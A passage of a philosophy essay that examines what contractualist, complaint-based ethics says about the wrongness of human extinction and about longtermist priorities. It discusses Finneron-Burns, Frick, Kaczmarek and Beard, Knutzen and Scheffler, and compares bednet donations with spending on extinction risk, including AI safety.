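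Another part of the paper may strengthen the citizens' claims. Scanlon evaluates principles by what would happen if people generally accepted them, and he discusses Parfit's example of pollution, where each act shortens someone's life by less than a minute but many such acts together seriously harm her. If everyone followed a principle that let them ignore catastrophic risks whenever they could save a dying patient, no one would ever reduce those risks, because some patient is always dying. A citizen could then object to the whole risk that people could have removed together, which might be far larger than the part Arthur can remove. In Arthur's country the whole risk is only one in a million, but if the risk of an AI catastrophe were 10%, her objection would be serious.

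It is less clear what this would require of Arthur. Scanlon thinks that when people need a shared norm to prevent some harm and have not yet established one, we should make some effort to get it accepted, for instance by publicly declaring that we are willing to comply. He thinks that quietly doing what the norm would require is not enough. A contractualist who worries about extinction might therefore have more reason to campaign for a public programme than to make Arthur's donation privately.

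## What complaint-based ethics says is wrong with human extinction

A contractualist who campaigns against extinction risks still has to explain what would be wrong with letting humanity die out. Scanlon's revised theory leaves this open, because it concerns how people's reasons add up and doesn't cover whether people who never exist have reasons at all. The usual explanation appeals to those people. As Beard and Kaczmarek describe it, so many happy lives would be lost that ending humanity would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", in Henry Sidgwick's phrase.

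Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, offers a contractualist alternative. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent a great many people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people to suffer pain or death.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the two reasons that concern existing people.

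### Why two of the reasons drop out

Besides the impersonalist restriction, Scanlon's theory contains what Beard and Kaczmarek call the *individualist restriction*, which says that whether a principle is justifiable depends only on individuals' reasons for objecting to it and to its alternatives. An objection to extinction must therefore belong to somebody and concern how extinction affects her.

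Finneron-Burns made an earlier version of the argument in her thesis, *What we owe to future people*. She distinguishes two ways of objecting to extinction on the grounds that billions of happy people would never be born. One is to object on behalf of these people, but on her view we owe no justification to people who never exist. The other is to object that the world would lose the value of their lives, but the impersonalist restriction rules out this kind of objection.

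She treats the loss of civilisation in the same way, and admits that she struggles to see the appeal of this objection to extinction. Following G. E. Moore, she thinks art and science matter only insofar as they matter to people. If no rational beings are left, nobody will miss them. Someone alive today may be distressed that it will all end, but that person's objection concerns their own distress.

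Pain, early death and trauma are different because they happen to people who exist. Extinction could traumatize the many people who want descendants, and others whose work, such as developing a cure for cancer, has much less point if no one will be around to benefit. A policy that forced people to stop having children would also violate their right to control their own bodies. One group with a legitimate complaint is enough to reject a principle, even if other people are indifferent.

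Finneron-Burns uses "current people" to mean whoever is alive when extinction happens, who may not be us. She also points out that extinction caused by an asteroid is wrong only if someone should have prevented it, because an asteroid cannot act wrongly.

### Three ways to die out

Suppose first that a war or an engineered pandemic kills all eight billion of us, painfully, within a week. Everyone alive has a complaint against a principle that permits people to cause this, or to stand by when they could easily prevent it. The strength of each person's complaint depends mostly on how much life they have left. A 30-year-old might lose fifty good years, while a 95-year-old might lose a few months.

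Under pairwise comparison, the 30-year-old's complaint is enough to defeat the principle unless someone has an equally strong complaint against forbidding the catastrophe. The other billions of complaints matter only for breaking ties. Under limited aggregation, nearly all of them count, which matters if preventing the catastrophe would itself cause deaths. But there are still at most eight billion complaints, and Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population is 12,500 times as large.

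Suppose that a failed physics experiment destroys the Earth in an instant. No one sees it coming or feels anything, so it causes no pain or trauma, and the only remaining complaint is about early death. Epicurus denied that death is bad for the person who dies, since she no longer exists when it comes. Finneron-Burns acknowledges this debate in the thesis and stipulates that premature death is a harm.

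The usual defence of this assumption compares two possible lives of the same person. The 30-year-old lives thirty years if the experiment goes ahead and eighty if it doesn't. She exists either way, so the missing fifty years are a loss to her, whereas a person who is never conceived suffers no such loss. She doesn't have to notice the loss to have a complaint, because she can object now, while she is alive, to a principle that permits the experiment. Finneron-Burns similarly argues that someone who secretly and painlessly sterilises people wrongs them even if they never find out, because the agreement that contractualists care about is hypothetical.

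People would have almost as strong a complaint against a painless extinction as against a violent one. A 30-year-old would lose fifty years of life either way. Even if each day of agony cancels a hundred good days, a week of it adds the equivalent of only about two more lost years.

Finally, suppose that everyone freely decides not to have children, and humanity dies out after about a century. Finneron-Burns concludes that if this decision is unanimous and harms nobody, no one could reasonably reject a principle that permits it.

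| How humanity ends | Who has a complaint | How strong the strongest complaint is | What numbers add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent catastrophe | Everyone alive | A whole remaining life, plus pain and terror | Pairwise: only a tie-breaker. Limited aggregation: up to eight billion claims |
| Painless, unforeseen catastrophe | Everyone alive | A whole remaining life | The same |
| Voluntary childlessness | Nobody, unless the last people suffer | Depends on how hard their old age is | Nothing if nobody suffers |

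All three extinctions prevent the same future people from existing. A longtermist who counts those people would consider the three almost equally bad, because even eight billion early deaths are very few compared with 100 trillion future lives.

### Peace, 99% and 100%

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared three outcomes, which the online profile *Derek Parfit* lists as peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people believe that the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

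He expected two groups to agree with him. The first is utilitarians, who would regret the loss of all future happiness. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes his description of the second group, who care about what Sidgwick called the ideal goods: the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Contractualism excludes both groups' reasons.

With today's population, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people, and the war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. Someone who adds up claims against death therefore concludes that the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars. She ranks the two differences as most people do, but Parfit's supporters will think she has overlooked what matters most, because she ignores that the last 80 million people were the only ones who could have rebuilt.

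Her view may even count against having survivors. If eight billion people die, there are as many claims against death in a world of sixteen billion as in a world where they are the whole population. But in the larger world, another eight billion people survive and lose friends and family. If only complaints matter, it is harder to justify causing the disaster that humanity survives.

Mogensen explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* why many people think extinction must be terrible for some reason besides the billions of deaths. Even if humanity does not die out, billions of people will still die, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference seems to be that others will survive them.

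### Bad without being wrong

Finneron-Burns can make two replies. She says she struggles to imagine a universally voluntary extinction that causes no physical or psychological harm, although one is possible in theory. Almost any way people might actually bring about extinction is therefore wrong under contractualism. She also distinguishes what is wrong from what is bad. Contractualism covers only what we owe to each other, and something can be regrettable even if no one has been wronged.

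The reply that this would rarely happen doesn't answer the objection. Parfit's supporters want to know whether the end of humanity matters in itself, and an unrealistic case is a good way to test that, just as Late Train is useful even though real delays have wider consequences. Finneron-Burns also begins her chapter on population size by saying that a theory has a virtue if it avoids permitting extinction, and contractualism does not fully meet this standard.

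The distinction between bad and wrong is more helpful. A contractualist can agree with Parfit that a war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99% of people, as long as she doesn't use this judgment to decide what people owe each other. But this condition creates a problem when humanity's survival conflicts with someone's claim, because she can't appeal to how bad extinction would be to justify overriding that claim.

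Suppose that a disaster has left only two groups of people alive, a thousand 30-year-olds on each of two islands that are about to flood, and you can rescue only one group. Everyone on the western island is infertile, while everyone on the eastern island can still have children. If each person stands to lose fifty good years, the claims balance, and perhaps you may save the eastern group so that humanity survives. But if there is one more person on the western island, both limited aggregation and pairwise comparison with tie-breaking imply that you must save the 1,001 people there, even though humanity will end with them. Few people would believe this, and adding that the result is regrettable hardly makes it more believable.

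A contractualist might answer that the western islanders have less to lose. They would grow old with nobody younger to look after them, so perhaps they have only the equivalent of 45 good years ahead. Limited aggregation then favours the eastern island until there are at least 1,112 people on the western one. Pairwise comparison favours the eastern island however many people live on the western one, because 50 years is more than 45. But both results depend entirely on how well the islanders' own lives would go. If the infertile western islanders were ten years younger, each would have more to lose than anyone on the eastern island, and pairwise comparison would favour them.

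### The last generation

A contractualist who wants to condemn voluntary extinction therefore has to appeal to the complaints of the people who would live through it. Their situation could be grim. Schools would close first, then universities, then hospitals. If the last child is born in 2030, the youngest person alive in 2100 will be 70, and there will be nobody to drive an ambulance or bring in the harvest.

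The decision to stop having children also cannot be unanimous when people make it, because some people will still be babies, and they will be harmed the most. They can have children when they grow up, but they may not want to, and they will already have lost the younger people who would have been born in the meantime.

Suppose that the collapse of medicine and farming shortens the youngest people's lives by ten years. Each would then have a claim about a fifth as strong as a 30-year-old's claim against death, and many of these claims together could outweigh a good deal. Whether they make it wrong not to have children depends on the competing claims. A woman who would have to bear and raise a child against her will also has a very strong claim, and her one child would do almost nothing for the old people of 2100. So each person may be free to refuse, even if everyone who refuses would be better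 off if enough others had children.

A principle could require something less drastic, such as generous support for anyone willing to become a parent. This would help if some people wanted children but couldn't afford them, but not in the case we are considering, where nobody wants children however much support is offered.

If people did have children to avoid being the last generation, those children would face the same problem. Because of the non-identity problem, most of them could not complain about having been created for this purpose, but they would have a reason to want successors of their own. The complaints of existing people could therefore keep humanity going for a very long time without anyone having a claim to exist. This resembles a pyramid scheme, since each generation recruits the next to avoid bearing the loss itself. It will also almost certainly end one day, when humanity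 dies out. If the final generation's lives are bad enough, its members may be able to complain about having been created at all, on the view that Finneron-Burns defended in 2016.

Even where these complaints are strong, they support much less than longtermists want. The last people need enough younger people to look after them, which is far fewer than 100 trillion. If machines could run the farms and hospitals, the last people might not need any younger people at all.

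Machines would not remove the despair. Finneron-Burns's thesis cites Samuel Scheffler, who thinks that many of our activities would lose their appeal if we knew that no one would come after us. She finds it plausible that most people would become less motivated and less confident that what they do is worthwhile. But this fits poorly with her treatment of civilisation. Many people would despair because they think it matters that humanity continues, whether or not they are there to see it. If that belief is mistaken, as she suspects, their distress is real but we could relieve it by correcting them. A cancer researcher has a better complaint, since her work becomes less useful when there are fewer future patients. But in a voluntary extinction she has agreed to this, and people who choose to be the last may be content.

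### What has to survive

In 'Humanity' (2024), Finneron-Burns asks what extinction is. Biologists say that a species is extinct when its last member has died, but she uses several cases to argue that many people who worry about human extinction care about something else.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can't rebuild the population. In The Stupid Virus, everyone survives but loses the ability to reason, so complex language, art and science disappear. In Hell on Earth, people go on living, but all their lives are wretched, perhaps because of a totalitarian world government. In other scenarios, humans disappear after uploading their minds to machines, or conscious AI systems take our place and live better than we ever did.

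Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord would count such machines as a continuation of humanity, but Finneron-Burns would not. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so on her definition humanity has ended in all of these cases. She draws on Bernard Williams to explain why the bodies matter. Which species writes the symphonies may be irrelevant from the point of view of the universe, but it matters to us that our own kind writes them.

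This changes what we should say about Parfit's wars. The 80 million survivors of the 99% war are about as many people as live in Germany, and they could presumably rebuild. If a war left only two people, humanity would be over even though the species was not. So humanity ends at some point between 80 million survivors and two, although Finneron-Burns admits that the point is vague. Passing that point makes no special difference to people's complaints, because each further death just adds one more.

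The new definition also allows for extinction without killing, as with the Stupid Virus. Everyone alive when the virus spreads still has a very strong complaint about losing her mind, and a contractualist could accept this complaint as readily as one about being killed. Their descendants, who never had the ability to reason, are in the same position as the people born into Parfit's depleted world.

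But a definition of humanity doesn't add anyone who could complain. Derek Shiller has argued that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives. Finneron-Burns can now say that humanity would not survive this, and that the survival of intelligent life without us is no better than extinction. On her 2017 view, however, the plan is wrong only if someone has a personal reason to object to it. People would clearly have such a reason if the plan involved force, and those who care about their own kind might object to milder versions, but nobody would have a reason to object if everyone volunteered.

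A defender of complaint-based ethics might look for complainants in the past. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that we would wrong our ancestors by squandering the sacrifices they made for later generations. In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2022) replies that their argument depends on an unsupported assumption about whether existential benefits exist and how important they are.

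If humanity is something separate from the individuals who make it up, its good can conflict with theirs. To be safe from climate change, for instance, we might have to cut consumption so far that people suffer. At the end of the 2024 paper, Finneron-Burns is not sure whether the value of humanity could ever outweigh that suffering. This question could hardly arise in the 2017 paper, because humanity's own good does not count on the view she took there. On that view, those who suffer could reject the policy unless other people had claims against climate change at least as strong as theirs.

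## Reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on adding up lives

Humanity's good can conflict with the good of individual people only if humanity matters apart from their claims. Contractualists can accept that it does, because their theory leaves room for values besides what we owe to each other, such as the value of the Grand Canyon. Several philosophers think that such values give us reasons to keep humanity going, and that these reasons don't depend on how many happy people extinction would prevent from being born.

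If they are right, an anti-aggregationist can agree that extinction would be a disaster. But longtermists also need a reason that gets stronger as the number of future people grows. It must favour a future of ten thousand years over one of a thousand, since otherwise longtermists have no reason to look very far ahead. It must also be strong enough, at least sometimes, to outweigh a present person's claim to be saved from death.

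### The Sphinx and the forest

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two answers to why we should ensure that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he defends, is that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, like a great work of art or a wonder of nature.

The first premise of his argument is that humanity has final value because of its capacities for language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art and science, and its sense of history. The second is that responding properly to something with final value includes being disposed to ensure its survival. Together, these premises imply that we have a reason to prevent extinction, although other considerations can defeat that reason. Neither premise is about benefits to people who might never exist.

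Frick adds, in reply to an objection about additional lives, that we can cherish and protect something without wanting more of it. He thinks we have a reason to prolong humanity's existence that isn't also a reason to make the population larger at any given time. If extinction is bad only because fewer happy people will ever live, it shouldn't matter whether many trillions of people live at once and then die out or the same number live over a much longer period.

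Finneron-Burns doubts that this argument works. There can be only one humanity, even if people live on several planets, so Frick's remark about not wanting more must apply to individual humans. But if we can respect the value of humans without creating any, we can let humanity die out. Frick has told her he does not intend this conclusion. We can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without building another one, but humanity lasts only if new people replace those who die. She thinks humanity is more like a forest. Someone who values a forest need not plant others, but does have to replace the trees that die.

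The forest analogy seems to support Frick's view more than it undermines it. A forester has a reason to plant trees, but only for the sake of the forest, and once there are enough trees, another makes no difference. As Finneron-Burns says, it is unclear how many people are enough for humanity, but the number is presumably far below 100 trillion. So Frick's reason to prevent extinction does not keep getting stronger as the number of future people grows.

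This reason favours ten thousand more years of human survival over a thousand, though perhaps not ten times as strongly. If someone burned down a medieval cathedral, we would usually judge how terrible this was without asking how many more centuries it could have stood.

### What we owe to people who made sacrifices

Kaczmarek and Beard (2020), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, stay closer to contractualism, because they look for someone who could complain. They imagine that Jeff needs a liver transplant. Michael, a stranger, donates part of his liver, which shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Most of us think Jeff has wronged Michael.

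Kaczmarek and Beard draw a general principle from this. Suppose that someone makes a great sacrifice that she was not obliged to make, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good. If that person then fails to promote this good, he wrongs her. Many of our ancestors gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the sake of posterity. If humanity dies out, their sacrifices will have achieved less than they could have. So even a unanimous and painless decision to end humanity would wrong them.

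Finneron-Burns argues that Jeff's case doesn't generalise easily. If you give your neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will start a college fund for their children, and they renovate their kitchen instead, they have not betrayed your trust, because they never agreed to anything. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours do betray your trust but may be justified in doing so. You trusted them to respond to the moral reasons your sacrifice gave them, which does not require an agreement. But giving up the new kitchen would also be a sacrifice, perhaps too large to ask of them.

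She also objects that it is unclear what would count as realising the full benefits of a sacrifice. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that they don't need a cut-off, because a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile. Theirs is the only proposal that seems to give longtermists what they want, because our ancestors' sacrifices would be more worthwhile if the future contained more good lives or lasted more centuries.

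Kaczmarek and Beard have to assume that existing can be good for someone. They point out that we are grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who disobeyed military orders and averted the firing of nuclear weapons during Cold War false alarms. Many of us would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war, so the two men did not make us better off than we would otherwise have been. But if our gratitude makes sense, it seems that they did something good for us. In Kaczmarek and Beard's argument, this benefit only helps to determine how strong a complaint the dead have against us, and they do not say that possible people have claims to it.

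The strength of that complaint depends on how we measure it. Suppose that a soldier died in 1944 to protect future generations. If his complaint grows in proportion to the good that we fail to achieve, he alone could object to extinction with the force of 100 trillion lost lives. An anti-aggregationist would reject this for the same reason that she rejects letting one living person object on behalf of the whole future. If his complaint depends instead on what he gave up, it can't be stronger than the complaint that he lost his life for nothing. It would get weaker as his sacrifice did more good, and the eighty years of peace since then, and the grandchildren born during them, may already have answered most of it.

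The dead also seem to have weaker claims than the dying. Suppose a doctor can either save a patient's life or give Jeff, who has Michael's liver, a few more good years. Treating Jeff would make Michael's sacrifice more worthwhile, but the doctor should clearly save the patient. If our ancestors' complaints are strong enough to be relevant, a limited aggregationist might add up millions of them, but the total would depend on how many people made sacrifices in the past.

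### Work that humanity has not finished

Kaczmarek and Beard call their principle the Unfinished Business Account. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, uses the name for a different idea and is sceptical of obligations to the past. Knutzen's idea comes from Jonathan Bennett, who wrote in 1978 that humanity has been "an exciting story" and that it would be a shame if the story stopped soon, with some long-term endeavours incomplete. Bennett did not think the happiness of possible people gives us any reason to create them. He regarded his attachment to humanity's future as a personal preference, but Knutzen tries to turn it into a reason that other people could accept.

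The argument depends on a distinction between two ways future culture can be valuable. Some activities, such as art, are worth continuing but would never be complete. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." Other activities have a goal. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, which we can make progress towards and might one day achieve. Knutzen says that such projects have *progress-value* if the goal is worth reaching for independent reasons. Extinction would be bad partly because it would stop us from reaching such goals.

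This value is separate from well-being. Suppose that people a thousand years from now discover a unified theory of all physical forces but are no happier as a result. Knutzen thinks the discovery would still make humanity's future more meaningful. Similarly, a shorter future in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential would be more meaningful than a long one with little cultural development, even though the long one might contain more total well-being.

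A sceptic may ask why this matters if it benefits nobody. Knutzen considers a chain of people holding lights that would look beautiful from space, where no one will ever see it. Forming the chain would be pointless, and perhaps scientific progress that doesn't improve anyone's well-being is pointless too. Knutzen replies that people can take part in science and find meaning in it, but has some sympathy for the worry.

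On this view, future people matter mainly because they carry on our unfinished projects. Knutzen compares them to runners in a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes, and a team doesn't run a better race because it has more members. If science takes 800 years to complete, and we have no other unfinished projects by then, this reason to prevent extinction does not favour a future of ten thousand years over one of a thousand. Knutzen accepts that extinction would no longer be bad in this way once the projects were finished, since the view is meant to explain only part of what is bad about extinction.

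Knutzen does not say how strong the reason is, but grants that making sure everyone has enough to eat may be more important than sending another probe into space. Yet he thinks that, of the two, only the probe could be a reason for humanity to continue, because hunger gives us a reason to feed any people there are, but no reason to make sure that there will be any.

### Why we need people after us

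The cancer researcher whose work loses its point in the last generation has a complaint about what extinction does to her own life. Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, argues that nearly all of us depend on future people in some such way, and that this gives us four kinds of reasons to care about them. In a review of the book, Greaves explains them roughly as follows:

- *Reasons of interest.* Many of our activities are worthwhile partly because humanity will survive us. A philosopher does not want to be "a solipsistic scribbler labouring at a private diary".
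- *Reasons of love.* Many of us love humanity, and we are distressed at the thought that something we love might come to an end.
- *Reasons of valuation.* We value beautiful singing, friendship and jokes, and extinction would destroy all of them.
- *Reasons of reciprocity.* Future people depend on us for their existence and their circumstances, and we depend on them for part of the value of our own lives.

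Greaves doubts that reasons of interest offer a real alternative to the utilitarian account. If they are self-interested, she finds it somewhat grotesque to give them much attention when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler denies that they are self-interested, saying that we have an interest in future generations partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that reasons of interest then add nothing new. If future generations matter to us because we value them, the reasons are those of love and valuation, which seem to describe our concern rather than justify it, and if they matter to us because they matter in themselves, the standard account already gives that reason.

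This is a good objection to reasons of interest, but its last step needs more argument here, because future generations could matter in themselves without mattering in proportion to their number. Humanity could have final value, as Frick thinks, and our love for it could be a fitting response to that value. Greaves shows that Scheffler's reasons need a justification, but the justification does not have to be a sum of well-being.

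Most of Scheffler's reasons do not depend on the number of future people being very large. The researcher needs only enough patients and colleagues to make her work worthwhile, which is far fewer than a quadrillion. Her reasons of interest may also cover only the near future, because few of us do anything that people will still use in a thousand years. Love of humanity gives reasons that extend further, and Scheffler wants the chain of generations to continue indefinitely. But Knutzen points out that Scheffler's account emphasises preserving what we already value, so on that account cultural stasis would be almost as good as progress.

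In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler argued that the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love, a claim that could threaten people alive today. His reason was that we cope fairly well with knowing that everyone now alive will die, but would be devastated to learn that nobody would come after us. Hiller argues that this reasoning is fallacious. At the very least, our calm about dying some day is weak evidence of what we would say to someone who could be saved today, since people who accept that they are mortal still seek emergency care.

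### A small but flourishing humanity

If we value humanity as we value a forest, a few thousand survivors living in misery might seem to be enough. Most defenders of these views can answer this objection. Frick says we have reason to ensure that humanity flourishes, not that it "grimly soldiers on", and Scheffler likewise cares about conditions in which people can flourish. Knutzen can add that people who spend all day looking for food will not complete science.

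Finneron-Burns asks whether Frick thinks humanity ends when flourishing stops, or continues but loses its value. Either way, she says, he should accept that extinction would not be bad if all future lives were wretched.

It is harder to exclude a small humanity that does flourish. Imagine that ten million people live in each century for the next million years, healthy and prosperous, with good universities and orchestras. That makes 100 billion people instead of 100 trillion. A total utilitarian would think that 99.9% of the value was missing, but on Frick's view it is not obvious that anything important is missing.

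Kaczmarek and Beard suggest that humanity's final value need not depend only on how long it lasts. One person who lived for two billion years might contribute less to that value than six billion people who lived together over the next five thousand years. Perhaps ten billion people could support a richer and more varied culture than ten million. But the gains from a larger population probably diminish, and they give us little reason to fill a galaxy. Many people would find the smaller future quite attractive, which may be evidence that they care about humanity in the way Frick describes.

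### Human or other successors

Finneron-Burns is the clearest critic of replacement, whereas Frick leaves open what would count as humanity surviving. Machines could have all the capacities that Frick says make us special. But he also imagines a world in which each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born, and says that much of what we value about humanity would be missing, including our traditions and the relationships between parents and children. Mogensen also describes Frick as wanting to conserve an existing thing of value. Someone who wants to conserve an old painting will not exchange it for a slightly better one.

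Scheffler thinks what matters is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue". Crocker (2021) doubts on his blog that the familiar causal links matter so much, and thinks we would have the same reasons to care about people connected to us in very unfamiliar ways. If Crocker is right, it is hard to explain why we should not care about artificial beings who loved our music and continued our research.

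Knutzen writes about human beings and does not discuss their replacement by other beings. If the goal is to understand nature, it seems not to matter who reaches it. Finneron-Burns reports that Bruce Tonn, who also writes about humanity's unfinished business, thinks artificial life forms could deserve the same ethical consideration as future humans. But if we care that *we* finish the work, replacement might be almost as bad as extinction.

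### How much humanity's survival could be worth

The table compares the four proposals with the longtermist's sum of future lives.

| Reason to prevent extinction | Does it grow with the number of future people? | Does it favour 10,000 years over 1,000? | Can it outweigh a claim to be saved from death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of future lives | Yes, without limit | Yes, ten times as strongly if the population is constant | Yes, if we may add up lives |
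| Humanity's final value (Frick) | Not beyond what humanity needs to flourish | Yes, perhaps only somewhat | Perhaps, if humanity would otherwise certainly end |
| Past sacrifices (Kaczmarek and Beard) | Yes, unless each complaint has a limit | Yes, with the same proviso | Probably not one against one |
| Unfinished projects (Knutzen) | No | Only if the projects take that long | Probably not |
| Present attachments (Scheffler) | Hardly | Love does, interest hardly | Doubtful |

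The last column is the least certain, because none of these philosophers says exactly how strong the reasons are. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, thinks this is a serious problem for Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard. He imagines a future in which all lives are barely worth living, and assumes that these philosophers would prefer it to extinction. He then changes one life at a time until all of them are barely *not* worth living, and assumes that the philosophers would now prefer extinction.

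At some point their preference has to change. If it changes as soon as the bad lives outnumber the good ones, humanity's special value can't outweigh even that tiny difference. If it changes later, they need to say when, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to do so. They could say that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good, just as neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius. But then they need to explain when extinction becomes definitely better. Fanciullo concedes that none of this shows that their views are false.

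The same difficulty arises whenever we weigh two different values. For example, nobody knows exactly how many broken arms we would have to prevent to justify demolishing a cathedral. Fanciullo's test also adds up many lives that are just short of worth living, whereas an anti-aggregationist would ask how strong each person's complaint is, and each of these people has only a weak one.

But this reply makes another problem worse. Any long and mostly happy future will contain someone whose life is terrible and who has a very strong complaint about having been created. If happy possible people have no claims to exist, something else has to justify letting humanity continue. Existing people's interest in having children may be enough for the next generation or two. If humanity's final value has to justify the generations after that, it must outweigh a complaint that strong, and it might then also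 outweigh a dying person's claim to rescue.

A contractualist who accepted this would have to let a value from outside her theory override what she owes someone. We do not think the Grand Canyon has such priority, since a ranger should not leave a hiker to die to protect the rock. The contractualist could instead appeal to Scheffler and say that people who love humanity have a *personal* reason to reject principles that forbid us to protect it. But then she has to compare one person's attachment with another person's life, and the life seems more important.

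The case of the two flooding islands suggests that humanity's survival has some independent weight. If we should rescue the thousand people on the eastern island, who can still have children, rather than the 1,001 on the western one, then humanity's survival is worth at least one life.

Humanity's survival is probably not worth eight billion lives. Suppose the western island is the rest of the world, and everyone there is infertile. If humanity's survival were worth more than eight billion lives, we ought to rescue the thousand and let nearly everyone else drown. Some of Parfit's supporters might accept this, but each of the eight billion could ask why she has to die so that people can live in the year 12,000, when none of those people has a claim to exist.

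Let us suppose, generously, that humanity's survival is worth eight billion lives, and that we may weight this value by its probability. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $4,000 on AI safety reduces the risk of catastrophe by about one in 25 billion, while spending it on bednets saves one life. If the catastrophe would end humanity, the AI safety donation is worth about 0.32 lives for the value of humanity's survival alone. If we also add up the risks to the eight billion people who would die, it is worth about 0.64.

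When we added up 100 trillion future lives, the same donation was worth 4,000 lives, and an estimate of 10²⁴ future people would raise this to 40 trillion. The figure of 0.64 does not depend on how many future people we expect. If the work is ten times as effective as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, it does about six times as much good as bednets. A longtermist could still recommend it, but she would need fairly reliable evidence that it works.

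## Whether these views favour spending on people alive today

*If contractualism, then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works with foundations, argues that if contractualism is true and donors have any duties at all, they ought to fund bednets rather than try to prevent extinction. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys and distributes the nets. People usually recommend bednets because they save many lives per dollar, but this argument rests on contractualism, which the paper doesn't try to prove.

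### From a football match to a bednet

The argument starts from Transmitter Room, a case in which we ought to free a technician from electric shocks even though millions of viewers will miss part of a match. Fischer and his collaborator conclude that we should prevent a few grave harms that would otherwise certainly happen, rather than any number of tiny harms.

This leaves room for limited aggregation, and they suspect that even Scanlon's tie-breaking argument leads there. Suppose we can either save Nora from death or save some other people from paraplegia. If there is one other person, we should save Nora. If there are two and we still save Nora, the second can complain that we are ignoring him, so perhaps we should hold a lottery weighted in her favour. Each further person shifts the odds towards the group, until we must save the group. A reader objected that we don't ignore the second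 person when we save Nora, because we have considered his claim and found it weaker than hers. This seems right, since the tie-breaking argument applies only when the competing claims are equally strong.

Fischer and his collaborator then extend their conclusion to risks, using ex ante claims. In their example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We can eliminate either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 saves two lives on average, while helping Amy saves half a life. But Amy's claim is fifty times as strong as any other, so they think we should probably help her.

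Finally, they argue that donors face a similar choice. They cite Toby Ord's estimates of the risk of extinction, which are one in a million for an asteroid strike and one in 30 for the largest man-made risk other than AI. They also mention the common assumption that a project might reduce the risk by one basis point, or a ten-thousandth. If a project removes a ten-thousandth of the man-made risk, it reduces each living person's risk of death by

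1/30 × 1/10,000 = 1/300,000

For the asteroid, the reduction is one in ten billion. (If a project could lower the probability of extinction itself by a full basis point, each person would gain one in 10,000, but no asteroid project could do this, because the whole risk is smaller.)

People who don't exist yet gain even less because, on the report's figures for sperm and eggs, any particular child is one of 700 quadrillion that the same couple could have had. Fischer and his collaborator reject the suggestion that we owe a justification to whoever turns out to exist in the future. Contractualism is supposed to explain why we care about morality, and they think most people don't care about justifying themselves to anyone in the far future. But many people don't care much about justifying themselves to poor strangers on another continent either. Fischer and his collaborator begin by asking us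 to imagine explaining our choice to a desperately poor person, and we can just as easily imagine explaining it to someone in the year 2500.

They give no dollar costs, but a recent grant lets us estimate some. According to *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, AMF will use $276 million to distribute 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029. GiveWell thinks that 46 million of these nets would not otherwise reach anyone, and that the nets will avert about 67,000 deaths. That is about $4,100 per death averted, not counting other funders' contributions. If we attribute all the averted deaths to the 46 million additional nets, each of those nets costs $6 and has about a one-in-690 chance of saving a life.

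If one person sleeps under each net, her claim is about 440 times as strong as that of someone a project protects from the man-made risk. Nets therefore take priority on the ex ante view. Fischer and his collaborator concede that AI could be an exception, because work on it would take priority if the danger to living people were large enough and donors could reduce it enough.

They have more trouble with futures of extreme suffering. They find it plausible that someone whose risk of fifty years of torture we can cut from 0.02% to 0.01% has a stronger claim than someone whose risk of death we can cut from 20% to 10%. But we could hardly justify to a child with malaria a choice to prioritise remote risks of torture, so they suggest that contractualists may ignore very small probabilities. They don't say how small a probability must be before we ignore it, though they measured Amy's claim by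 its expected value.

### Mary's billion dollars

A reader who replied to Rethink Priorities imagines that a rare disease will certainly kill Mary unless we spend a billion dollars on a cure. The 330 million Americans could pay for it by giving up three dollars each, about the price of a bed net. A net might raise even an unusually vulnerable person's chance of survival by only 0.3 percentage points, and the average is lower. So on a strict ex ante view, Mary's claim is stronger than any net recipient's, and we should cure her. At GiveWell's cost per death averted, spending the billion dollars on nets would save about 240,000 people. The case of the two missiles raises the same problem, but this one involves the charity that contractualists are supposed to prefer.

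Fischer's main reply, which another reader had already suggested, is that claims against death are relevant to each other. We can then add up many small reductions in the risk of death until they outweigh Mary's claim, but we still can't do the same with ice creams. The table shows which claims we have to count under this reply.

| Option | How much it reduces one person's risk of death |
|---|---|
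| Curing Mary | From certain to zero |
| Giving someone a net | 1 in 690 |
| Reducing the largest man-made risk other than AI | 1 in 300,000 |
| Reducing the risk from asteroids | 1 in 10 billion |

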